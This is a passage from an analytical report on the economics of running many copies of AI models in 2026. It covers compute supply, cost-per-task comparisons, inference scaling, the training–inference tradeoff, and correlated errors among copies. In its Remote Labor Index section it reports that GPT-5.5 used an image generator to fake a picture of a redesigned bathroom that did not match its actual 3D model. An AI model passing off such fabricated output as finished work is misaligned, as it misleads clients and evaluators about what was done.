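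The report came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it. Google also competes with Meta, so a shortage of chips may not have been its only reason to limit the supply. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said publicly that a lack of computing power was holding back the growth of its cloud business, whose backlog of orders nearly doubled in one quarter, according to The Express Tribune. Smaller developers had similar trouble, including Moonshot with its later model Kimi K3. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times of day and offered them incentives to work at other times.

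By the end of the year it was less clear that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" over the preceding weeks. Soon afterwards, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported talk among brokers that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use. But Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated on 18 November, still described demand as outstripping supply. Epoch AI also estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year.

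Both could be true if the spare servers belong to start-ups with few customers while the leading developers still want more than they can get. It is too early to tell whether the surplus will last. If it does, the second premise (that there is hardware to run the copies) will look stronger than it did in the spring. But a company with a weaker model could also rent cheap servers to run more instances.

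## When a better model beats a larger number of cheaper ones

Many instances of a weaker model can get more work done than fewer instances of a better one, depending on how much more the better model costs per task and how much more often it succeeds.

### A thousand units of compute

Suppose a company has K units of inference compute. An attempt at a task costs c₁ units on model 1 and c₂ units on model 2, and its average value, counting failures as zero, is v₁ or v₂. Model 1 makes K / c₁ attempts, worth K × v₁ / c₁ in total, and the sum for model 2 has the same form. Model 2 is therefore the better use of the compute when

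v₂ / v₁ > c₂ / c₁

The budget K cancels out, so a company with a million chips should choose the same model as one with a hundred if they face the same tasks. The better model can cost more to run, as long as its value rises by a larger factor than its cost. This condition is a more exact version of the third premise of the argument from copying, that a better model does not cost proportionately more to run.

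In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 units of compute and a choice of two models. Model A uses 1 unit per attempt and model B uses 4, so the company can make 1,000 attempts with A or 250 with B.

| Kind of task | A's success rate | B's success rate | Tasks A completes | Tasks B completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 60% | 200 | 150 |
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 10 | 25 |
| Beyond A | 0% | 2% | 0 | 5 |

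B is better than A in every row, but on easy tasks it is only three times as good for four times the cost, so A is the better value. On hard tasks B is ten times as good, so it is worth the higher cost. In the last row A always fails, so running more instances of it doesn't help.

The table assumes an endless supply of different tasks. A company with only one easy task could spend 4 units on four attempts by A or on one attempt by B. If A's attempts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

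1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ = 59%

against 60% for B. A's advantage has gone, because some of its attempts repeat work that an earlier one had already finished. On a hard task, four attempts by A succeed 4% of the time and one by B succeeds 10% of the time. (Attempts by the same model often share mistakes, so the true figures for A are probably lower.)

The company could save compute by stopping as soon as A succeeds. A would then need an average of 5 units of compute per easy task, compared with 6.7 for B. But the company has to recognise a success in order to stop, and the table doesn't include the work of checking for one.

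Checking a piece of work usually takes about the same effort whichever model produced it. If checking takes the equivalent of half a unit of compute, an attempt takes 1.5 units with A and 4.5 with B, and each model completes 133 easy tasks. If checking takes 2 units, A completes 67 easy tasks and B completes 100. Adding the same amount of checking to every attempt makes B less expensive relative to A, which favours quality. In much office work, a person's time to read the result costs more than the tokens, so the cost of checking may well matter more than the difference in running cost.

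Unnoticed failures can also do harm. If each failed easy task does a quarter as much harm as a success does good, A's 800 failures cancel out all 200 of its successes, while B's 100 failures cancel out only 25 of its 150.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats such losses as part of the cost of a worker. Its model concerns the choice between a human and an AI worker, but the same logic applies to two AI models. The employer adds a penalty for unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation, then gives the whole task to the worker with the lowest total cost, unless there is a tie or a rule reserves a share for humans. Different tasks can go to different workers, so an organisation may still use both kinds.

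### Why weaker models stay in use

Ide and Talamàs model a whole market making this choice, with the owners of compute renting it to the highest bidder. An AI agent that solves a share z of the problems it encounters produces z units of output on average, so a firm can afford to pay up to z for the compute that agent uses.

Suppose one AI solves 80% of problems and another solves 60%, and each needs one unit of compute. Firms using the first can bid 0.8 for the unit, so firms using the second, which can bid only 0.6, get no compute. Ide and Talamàs prove that if several AIs need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the most advanced one. If the weaker AI in the example needed just half a unit, it would produce 1.2 per unit of compute, and firms using it could outbid firms using the better one for that work. Models that need much less compute can therefore coexist with the best, and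 Ide and Talamàs give GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku as examples.

Human workers of different ability coexist without any difference in cost. They all use the same resource, time, but an employer can't use an hour of a junior lawyer's time to get an hour of a senior partner's work. Robots are a little like people in this way. Ide and Talamàs expect old and new robots to work side by side because their makers build them for particular surroundings, whereas the chips that ran last year's AI model can run this year's.

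A cheaper model can also remain useful by consulting a better one. With only one AI in the market, no firm uses it both as a worker and as the expert whom workers consult, because the expert couldn't solve any problem the worker couldn't. With two AIs of different ability, the more capable one can help the other. Anthropic already offers a similar arrangement for its own models, in which a developer can let a cheaper model do a job and consult Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, when it gets stuck (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). An engineer at the software company Datadog likened Fable to an incident commander that sends faster models out to gather information, though Anthropic selected that testimonial for its launch.

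The prices of leading models in November 2026, as Franzen gives them or as they follow from the percentages there, were fairly close together:

| Model | Developer | Dollars per million input tokens | Dollars per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 10 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4 | 20 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 4 | 20 |

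Kimi K2.6, at $4 per million output tokens, is far cheaper than any of these.

The market fits the prediction only loosely. In the results published with Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, GPT-6 Astra scores below Fable on every test that both took, and it costs 25% more per token. On a strict reading of Ide and Talamàs, nobody should rent compute to run Astra. But Anthropic chose the tests, and a single number z cannot describe models with different strengths. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable at automating business processes, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Fable in head-to-head comparisons of office work, at half the price per token. For safety reasons, Anthropic also sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, whatever the customer would pay for Fable's answer.

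Token prices also include the developer's profit, so Fable may use much more or much less than twice as much computation per token as Opus. A customer can apply the value-to-cost condition using prices, but a developer deciding what to run on its own chips needs to use the underlying costs.

### Paying for longer thinking

Inference scaling can improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by using more inference compute on each task. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts from which the software picks one. Many recent models have an effort setting that controls this use of compute, and Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max.

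Quality that comes from longer thinking is a problem for the argument from copying. Copying a model's file duplicates the quality stored in its weights, but longer thinking requires extra compute on every task.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if a model needs 100 times more inference per task to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only 1% as many instances of it. Davidson's 300,000 instances of GPT-4 would shrink to 3,000. Alternatively, all 300,000 could run at a hundredth of the speed. With the same slowdown, Amodei's instances, which work at 10 to 100 times human speed, would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

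Ord concluded that the first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, at least for a while. Governments could then see demonstrations of these systems before the systems changed the economy. The argument depends on where developers spend their compute. Ord's 1% applies to a world where trained models improve slowly and most of the growth goes into running them for longer.

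The cost ratio in the value-to-cost condition is 100 here. If plenty of equally valuable tasks are available, the extra spending is worthwhile only where the ordinary setting succeeds less than 1% of the time, because no success rate can exceed 100%. At higher success rates, the company would do better to attempt 100 different tasks once each. Spending 100 times more can still make sense when one task matters a great deal, such as finding the fault that has shut down a hospital's computers.

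Fortunately, users don't have to spend it on everything. Ord notes that they can put 1,000 times more compute into a hard mathematics problem than into a simple task, whereas a larger model costs more on every task, including the trivial ones. Suppose one task in a hundred needs 100 times the ordinary compute. The average cost is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

or about twice the ordinary cost, so the chips get through half as many tasks instead of 1% as many. Ord's figure is right for work that is hard throughout, and much too pessimistic for a typical mixture.

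Ord reports that, with current techniques, longer thinking also often reaches a point where more compute no longer helps, though developers keep finding ways to push that point further out. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

The plateau varies by model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's own test results on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks. Fable 5 solved about 11.5% of the tasks at low effort and 30.9% at max, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 5% to 6% at every effort setting. Even at its lowest setting, Fable solved about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5 did at its highest. A company with only GPT-5.5 could not have closed that gap by raising the effort setting, although separate attempts by many instances might have solved some more tasks.

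### Two tests with prices attached

FrontierCode 2.0, a later version of the AI company Cognition's programming test, measures whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Franzen reports that in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 at High effort cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 at Max effort got nearly the same score but cost $12.82 per task, even though its tokens are half the price.

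For $1,000, then, a company could make 149 attempts with Fable or 78 with Opus, and each attempt would be about equally likely to succeed. The better model also gives the larger numbers. Opus must have used far more tokens, probably two to four times as many. (The range is wide because re-reading stored text costs the same on both models, and the split between that and other tokens is unknown.)

This comparison may understate Opus's value for money. Fable at Max effort cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at the next setting down. If Max effort is similarly wasteful for Opus, Opus might have scored nearly as well at a lower setting for much less than $12.82. A fair test would compare each model at its most economical setting. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, which suggests that Fable's advantage is mainly on difficult tasks.

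The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the AI data supplier Scale AI built it from real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, design and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports 240 projects, which together took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare a model's work with the professional's, and the model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

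Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, that is about 99 successes for Fable and 51 for Opus. If the two Claude models used the same number of tokens per project, Fable would cost roughly twice as much for 1.94 times the successes, so they would be almost equal in successes per dollar. Fable ran at High effort and Opus at its highest setting, so Fable may have used fewer tokens and had clearly more successes per dollar. Anthropic's table doesn't list the cost per project, which would be needed to settle the comparison.

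Spending limits from an earlier round of tests allow a rougher calculation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026, Fable 5 scored 15.8% with a limit of $150 per project, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with a limit of $50. If every project had used its whole budget, each success would have cost about $950 with Fable and $600 with Opus, making the cheaper model the better buy. But the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach, so both models actually cost less, and the ratio of their costs per project could differ from three to one.

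Someone also has to check whether the work is acceptable. With the same limits, a checking cost of about $60 per project would have made the two models tie. The testers tried to automate the checking and failed. Their AI judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%, and it overrated GPT-5.5 by even more. One reason is that an AI judge has to operate professional software, which AI agents still do poorly. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only a judge who opened the 3D model could see that the picture didn't match. If a skilled person needs about an hour to find a mismatch like that, $60 is realistic.

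Suppose a client with one particular project tries an AI first and pays a freelancer $200 if the result is no good. Fable 5.2 saves the freelancer's fee 41.3% of the time, so it is worth spending up to $83 on the attempt, including checking the result. For Opus 5.5, the limit is $43. The client should choose Fable if it costs less than $40 more than Opus, even if it costs three times as much. When a task has to be done anyway and failure is expensive, the client should compare models by the difference in their costs rather than the ratio.

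By the same reasoning, an attempt by Opus 4.8 was worth only $17 in mid-2026, a third of its spending limit. Ord's worry that AI could cost more than human labour was quite plausible for this work at the time, but it is less so for Fable 5.2, unless running it on a typical project costs more than $83. The $200 is a median, and the average project was worth nearly three times as much, so larger jobs leave more room for spending on AI. The AI models were also no worse at projects that had taken people longer.

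Better models explain only part of the rise in these scores since the index began. The first tests had a spending limit of $30 per task, according to Scale AI, and the best agent scored 2.5%. Later tests added better tools and a second AI agent, which criticised the first agent's work until the second agent accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that larger budgets produced better results with this loop, which makes it a form of inference scaling.

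### How long a high running cost lasts

Anthropic's models illustrate the falling cost of a given ability that Epoch AI measured. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which it described as less than half the price of its earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Within about two months it launched Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By November, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with Fable 5's 15.8% in the middle of the year, and its price was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

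That is a 60% cut in the token price in about five months, with a better score. Epoch AI's estimate of a 47% fall every quarter would mean a 65% cut over the same period. At Epoch AI's rate, an ability that costs 100 times too much to run today would be affordable in about 22 months. Ord's shortage of instances is therefore temporary for any fixed ability. The shortage could still determine who gets to use a new ability first, and 22 months is a long time for a leader to have an ability that rivals lack.

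Prices for the newest models have moved less predictably. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic kept the base price the same when it released Fable 5.1 in September and cut the charge for re-reading stored text by 75%. Yet a task cost 20% more than on Fable 5, according to a post by the testing company Artificial Analysis in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). The new model must have used more tokens. It also took first place in the company's index, so customers were paying more for a better result. Fable 5.2 then cut the token price by 20%, but the cost of a task may not have fallen by as much, because the number of tokens could have changed too.

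Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can reduce running costs. A developer can collect the answers a model gives after long reasoning and train a second model to give equally good answers without it. The best-documented example in Ord's report is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict those better moves, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated this for 40 days.

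With search, the finished program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results between players, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network alone still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had moved much, but not all, of what the search found into the weights, where every copy could use it without searching. A player 2,130 points behind can expect to score about one point in 200,000 games, so even a large number of copies of the network alone would have been no match for one copy that could search.

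It is less clear how far this works for language models. In October 2025, Ord knew of no laboratory that had repeated the cycle with one as successfully as DeepMind did with Go. He thought it might stall after a few rounds or work only in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A single round is easier, and OpenAI reportedly used many runs of its o1 model to produce training data for o3. A developer that does this runs the long thinking during training, so that the instances don't each have to repeat it.

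## Why spending on training pays more when many copies run

Training a model more so that it needs less thinking when it runs saves compute on every copy, so a developer that runs a thousand times as many copies saves a thousand times as much. In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI turned this observation into a formula for how a developer's output grows as it gets more chips.

### Four times the output from twice the chips

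Let T be the training compute, I the total inference compute, and f(T, I) the output, which could be lines of good code. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that doubling I doubles the output, because twice as many instances do twice as much work. (Whether the work of many copies really adds up like this is a separate matter.) In symbols,

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

where g(T) is what one unit of inference compute produces with a model of that training.

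They also assume that a developer can trade training compute against inference compute at a steady rate, c. If it trains with x times less compute, it can get the same output by using x^c times more inference:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

With c = 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference. With c = 2, it needs a hundred times. Since x can be any number, we can set it equal to T:

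f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

g(1) is a constant, so output is proportional to I × T^c.

Suppose c = 1 and a developer uses 10²⁶ operations for training and another 10²⁶ for inference. Doubling either one alone doubles the developer's output, so doubling both takes twice as much total compute and produces four times the output. For other values of c, doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+c). This is Romer's replication argument again, with the training run in place of the disk drive's design.

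### Why an army of tanks has no such term

An army can also spend money on quality, for instance by training its tank crews. But it has to divide that money among them. If it has N crews and a training budget E, each crew gets E/N. Suppose a crew's value rises with the power c of what the army spends on it. All the crews together are then worth

N × (E/N)^c

With c = 1, N cancels out and the total is E. For any c, doubling both the crews and the budget only doubles the total. Armour works the same way, because the steel on one Tiger tank doesn't protect the next. Every instance of an AI model benefits from the whole training run, so the developer's formula has T where the army's has E/N.

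A better design improves every tank, but ten times as many engineers would not have let Henschel build a Tiger from a tenth of the metal, so the exponent on design work must have been close to zero. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that ordinary economies also get increasing returns from research, but they argue that AI workers, unlike human workers, can benefit from copying as well.

### Who gains most from a better model

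Suppose more training raises every instance's output by 10%. A company with 10,000 instances gains the equivalent of 1,000 more, while a company with 100 gains the equivalent of 10. The larger company can therefore afford to pay a hundred times as much for the same improvement. An extra chip is also worth more to a company with a better model to run on it. Economists call model quality and chips complements because having more of one makes the other more valuable.

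Training and inference still compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If c = 1, meaning that ten times the training compute cuts the inference compute needed tenfold, the developer could use 10 units for each and get the same output for 20 units instead of 101. In general, the best share of compute for training is c/(1 + c), which is half when c is 1 and two-thirds when c is 2.

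With that split and c = 1, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute produces a hundredth of the leader's output. If the rival got the leader's weights, it could use all its chips for inference and would produce a fifth of the leader's output. Under this formula, keeping the weights secret is therefore very valuable to the leader.

Developers seem to train more when they expect heavy use. They can overtrain a model, making it smaller and training it on more text than would be best if only the cost of training mattered. This uses extra compute during training but makes every later token cheaper to generate. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that, across eight kinds of task, counting the cost of inference shifts the best choice far towards overtraining. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found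 that developers have been moving in that direction, with models shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would minimise the cost of training.

### How good the trade is, and how far it goes

Everything here depends on c. The most detailed estimates are from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023). Epoch AI's article on allocation reproduces their results. The table converts their figures into multiples and adds the average c they imply.

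| Technique | Largest change in training | Largest change in inference | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16 times | 5 times | 0.6 |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | 10 times | 10 times | 1 |
| Tree search, as in AlphaGo Zero | 40 times | 40 times | 1 |
| Many attempts, expensive checking | 10 times | 28 times | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 2 |

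A developer running many instances wants to spend more compute on training to save compute on inference, which can be done by overtraining or pruning. These techniques have the lower values of c, at which doubling all compute gives three to four times the output. The higher values come from the opposite trade, replacing training with many attempts. An optimist who uses c = 2, and so expects eight times the output, is probably using a rate that applies only to that opposite trade.

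Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. To score 70%, models with the larger amount of training needed about 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth as much training needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, which makes c about 1.16. Token counts also overstate the difference in computation, because a model with a tenth of the training is typically about a third of the size and so uses about a third as much computation per token. Adjusting for this lowers c to roughly 0.7. Any value above zero gives increasing returns, but at 0.7 they are clearly weaker than in the standard example.

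The rate also varies with the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token of thinking raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, an easier test of AI agents, the smaller model gained more per token. So for the hardest work, where a quality lead matters most, longer thinking is a poor substitute for training.

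Every technique has a limit, and even several together usually cover only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a growing developer doesn't need a wider range. Suppose the trade works only while T is between one and ten times I. A developer at the bottom of this range can increase T tenfold and then I tenfold, which restores the original ratio. With c = 1, its output has grown a hundredfold, and it can repeat the two steps. This works only if the same trade is available at every scale.

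More training can't indefinitely reduce the computation a model needs for a task, because every task requires some minimum. Erdil and Besiroglu put the absolute minimum for producing a token at about one operation. Kimi K2.6 uses roughly 64 billion, which would have to be halved about 36 times to reach that minimum. The practical limit will come much sooner, since a model that already does a task perfectly and briefly has little left to gain from training.

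Another weakness of the formula is that it measures output, not income. A developer that sells four times as much code may have to charge less for each line. If the price falls by half, income only doubles, and the returns are no longer increasing.

An example from Erdil and Besiroglu shows how much these limits matter. They imagine an economy in which AI makes chips, half the chips do training, the other half do the work, and no chip ever wears out. With c = 1, each doubling of the chips eventually doubles T, so growth keeps accelerating. If the chip stock starts by growing 50% a year, their equations give an infinite number of chips after 3.14 years. The example helps explain the mechanism but is not a forecast.

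### Fixed and recurring costs in GATE

Epoch AI includes the same tradeoff in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how investment in AI could change the economy. GATE treats the weights as non-rival, meaning many copies can use them at once, so training is a fixed cost and inference is a recurring one.

As in Davidson's estimate for GPT-4, the number of "digital workers" on a task is its inference compute divided by R, the compute that one worker needs. In GATE, however, R depends on training:

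R = minimum × (training the task requires ÷ training of the best model)^m

The exponent m has the same role as c, and GATE assumes it is between 1 and 2. The formula applies until the best model has all the training the task requires. After that, R stays at its minimum.

If a task requires 10²⁷ operations of training and the largest run so far has used 10²⁶, then with m = 1 each digital worker costs ten times the minimum. Doubling the training run halves that cost, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Once the run reaches 10²⁷ operations, further training doesn't make workers on this task any cheaper.

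Extra inference can also make up for only so much missing training. In one of GATE's examples, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations can use up to 100 times the ordinary inference. With m = 2, this lets it do tasks that require up to 10³¹ operations of training, but it can't do harder tasks no matter how much is spent on inference. The T^c term therefore applies to each task only within a limited range of difficulty. It can apply for longer across a whole economy, because better models keep making new tasks possible.

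GATE assumes a single planner who divides all the compute for the common good. It can show why the economy would train large models and run them widely, but not whether one developer can stay ahead of another.

### The case for small budgets

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage will shrink even if it always outspends everyone else. Their measure is training loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is low when it gave a high probability to the one that actually came next. The loss L falls with training compute C according to

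L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times more compute removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

In their main scenario, a small developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 annually. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8, and both developers get the full benefit. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's fourteenfold. Their formula gives these results:

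| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then closes, even though the leader's budget lead keeps growing. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

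Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who pays a fixed price per token. This user catches up even faster, because running costs fall so quickly. But that comparison covers only the quality of each token, and a user who spends a thousand times as much at the same price still gets a thousand times as many tokens.

The assumption that algorithmic progress helps everyone equally looks doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to changes that help large training runs more than small ones. Improvements that work equally well at every scale made up only about 10% of the total at 2023 levels of compute. If this is right, the models a developer can train for $1,000 would improve much more slowly than the table implies, and the gap would last longer.

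Loss is a disputed measure. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. That omission is large, because capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as the best open-weight models have improved, according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Two developers' models could therefore have nearly equal losses but quite different capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result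 holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data.

### Gaps that close and gaps that stay open

After ten years in that scenario, the leader has trained with about 340,000 times more compute. Its advantage in loss is small and shrinking. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with c = 1, the extra training compute would make each unit of inference 340,000 times more productive, if the tradeoff held over that range.

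Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* how the same difference in compute can look negligible on one measure and enormous on another. They prove that the performance gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually persists and may grow.

For example, suppose that one model makes an error on 1% of steps and a better one on 0.1%, and that a single error ruins a task. The first model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance at about 693 steps. If some years later their error rates have fallen to 0.1% and 0.01%, the gap between those rates has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the gap in task length has grown from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

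Which measure matters depends on the work. A firm that sorts invoices needs only so much accuracy, and a cheap model will eventually provide it, but a firm that wants an agent to complete ever longer projects will keep paying for the leading developer's model. Competition also matters. Chess programs on ordinary phones can already beat world champions, so a stronger program helps only against other programs. Military and commercial rivals usually compete against others who also use AI, so a stronger model still helps them.

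Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when the richer side uses its growing inference budget to do more tasks, with the same compute for each. If output is linear in I, the side with ten times the inference compute does ten times the work, even when the two models are identical. If the models converged in quality, the outcome would then depend on how many chips each side has.

### What leading models did in 2026

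The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many tests on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI found this acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, but not on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

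Gundlach and colleagues expect the leader to improve while others catch up, so faster progress at the top doesn't refute them. Moonshot's models are a better test of their view. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and GPT-5, much more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, two points lower. Moonshot had almost matched GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, but by then the leading model scored 155.

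Moonshot released five main models between July 2025 and July 2026, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. On release, they were about 7, 4, 7, 8 and 5 points behind the best model then available. Each score is uncertain by several points, so these figures are no evidence that the gap is closing or widening. Moonshot's budget may also have grown during the year, whereas Gundlach and colleagues describe a fixed budget.

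Broader comparisons are mixed too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the four leading companies were within 25 points of each other in March on a rating based on human votes, which means that people would prefer the top company's answer only about 54% of the time. But the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 index points. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the true lag may be somewhat longer.)

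A lead of four to seven months is short compared with the working life of a tank design. A developer with few chips may not recoup the cost of a large training run in that time. A developer running millions of instances gets better work from all of them during those months, so it has the strongest reason to pay for the next improvement before rivals match the last one.

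## What many copies of one model achieve together

In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output is proportional to inference compute, so a thousand instances do a thousand times the work of one. This is the fourth premise of the argument from copying, and how well it holds depends on the kind of work. Some work consists of separate tasks, such as processing ten thousand insurance claims. Some is a search where one success is enough, such as looking for a proof that a computer can check. Some is a joint project whose parts have to fit together, such as designing an aircraft.

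The assumption that more copies do proportionally more work is safest for separate tasks. Ten instances can process ten times as many insurance claims as one, provided there are enough claims. If a model misreads 1% of claims, 10,000 claims will contain about 100 errors however many instances share the work. But those errors may be less varied than the errors of a hundred different clerks, because every copy may misread the same kind of claim. For example, the copies may get every claim about a flooded basement wrong. That mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but it seriously harms those claimants until then.

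### Searching with a checker

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and a checker recognises a correct answer. If n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred attempts and nearly 100% with a thousand. A model that usually fails could therefore solve most problems if its owner ran enough instances. The same reasoning applies to large-scale searches for software flaws.

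However, copies of one model are not fully independent. Two instances with the same prompt usually write different answers, because the software picks each token partly at random. But p, the chance of solving a given problem, depends on the weights, which every copy shares. If the model lacks an idea that the proof needs, p may be zero for every copy.

A model's average success rate on one attempt per problem doesn't show how much extra copies would help. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems this way. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, a hundred copies would solve practically all of them. If it has a 20% chance on half the problems and none on the rest, a hundred copies would solve about half. If it always solves the same tenth, the other 99 copies would add nothing.

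### Errors that models share

Most measurements of shared errors compare different models. Copies of one model should be at least as similar to each other as different models are, so these measurements probably understate how often copies make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one set of test questions, 71 on another, and 20 on scoring job applicants' résumés. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

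Without a checker, a common substitute is to take a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried this with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model managed 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect checker would have been far more useful than a vote. (Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a checker in real work might not accept.)

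*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts shared errors into a number of independent voters. If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 votes. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes consisted of seeing a contradiction where there was none. The formula also gives a ceiling of 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes.

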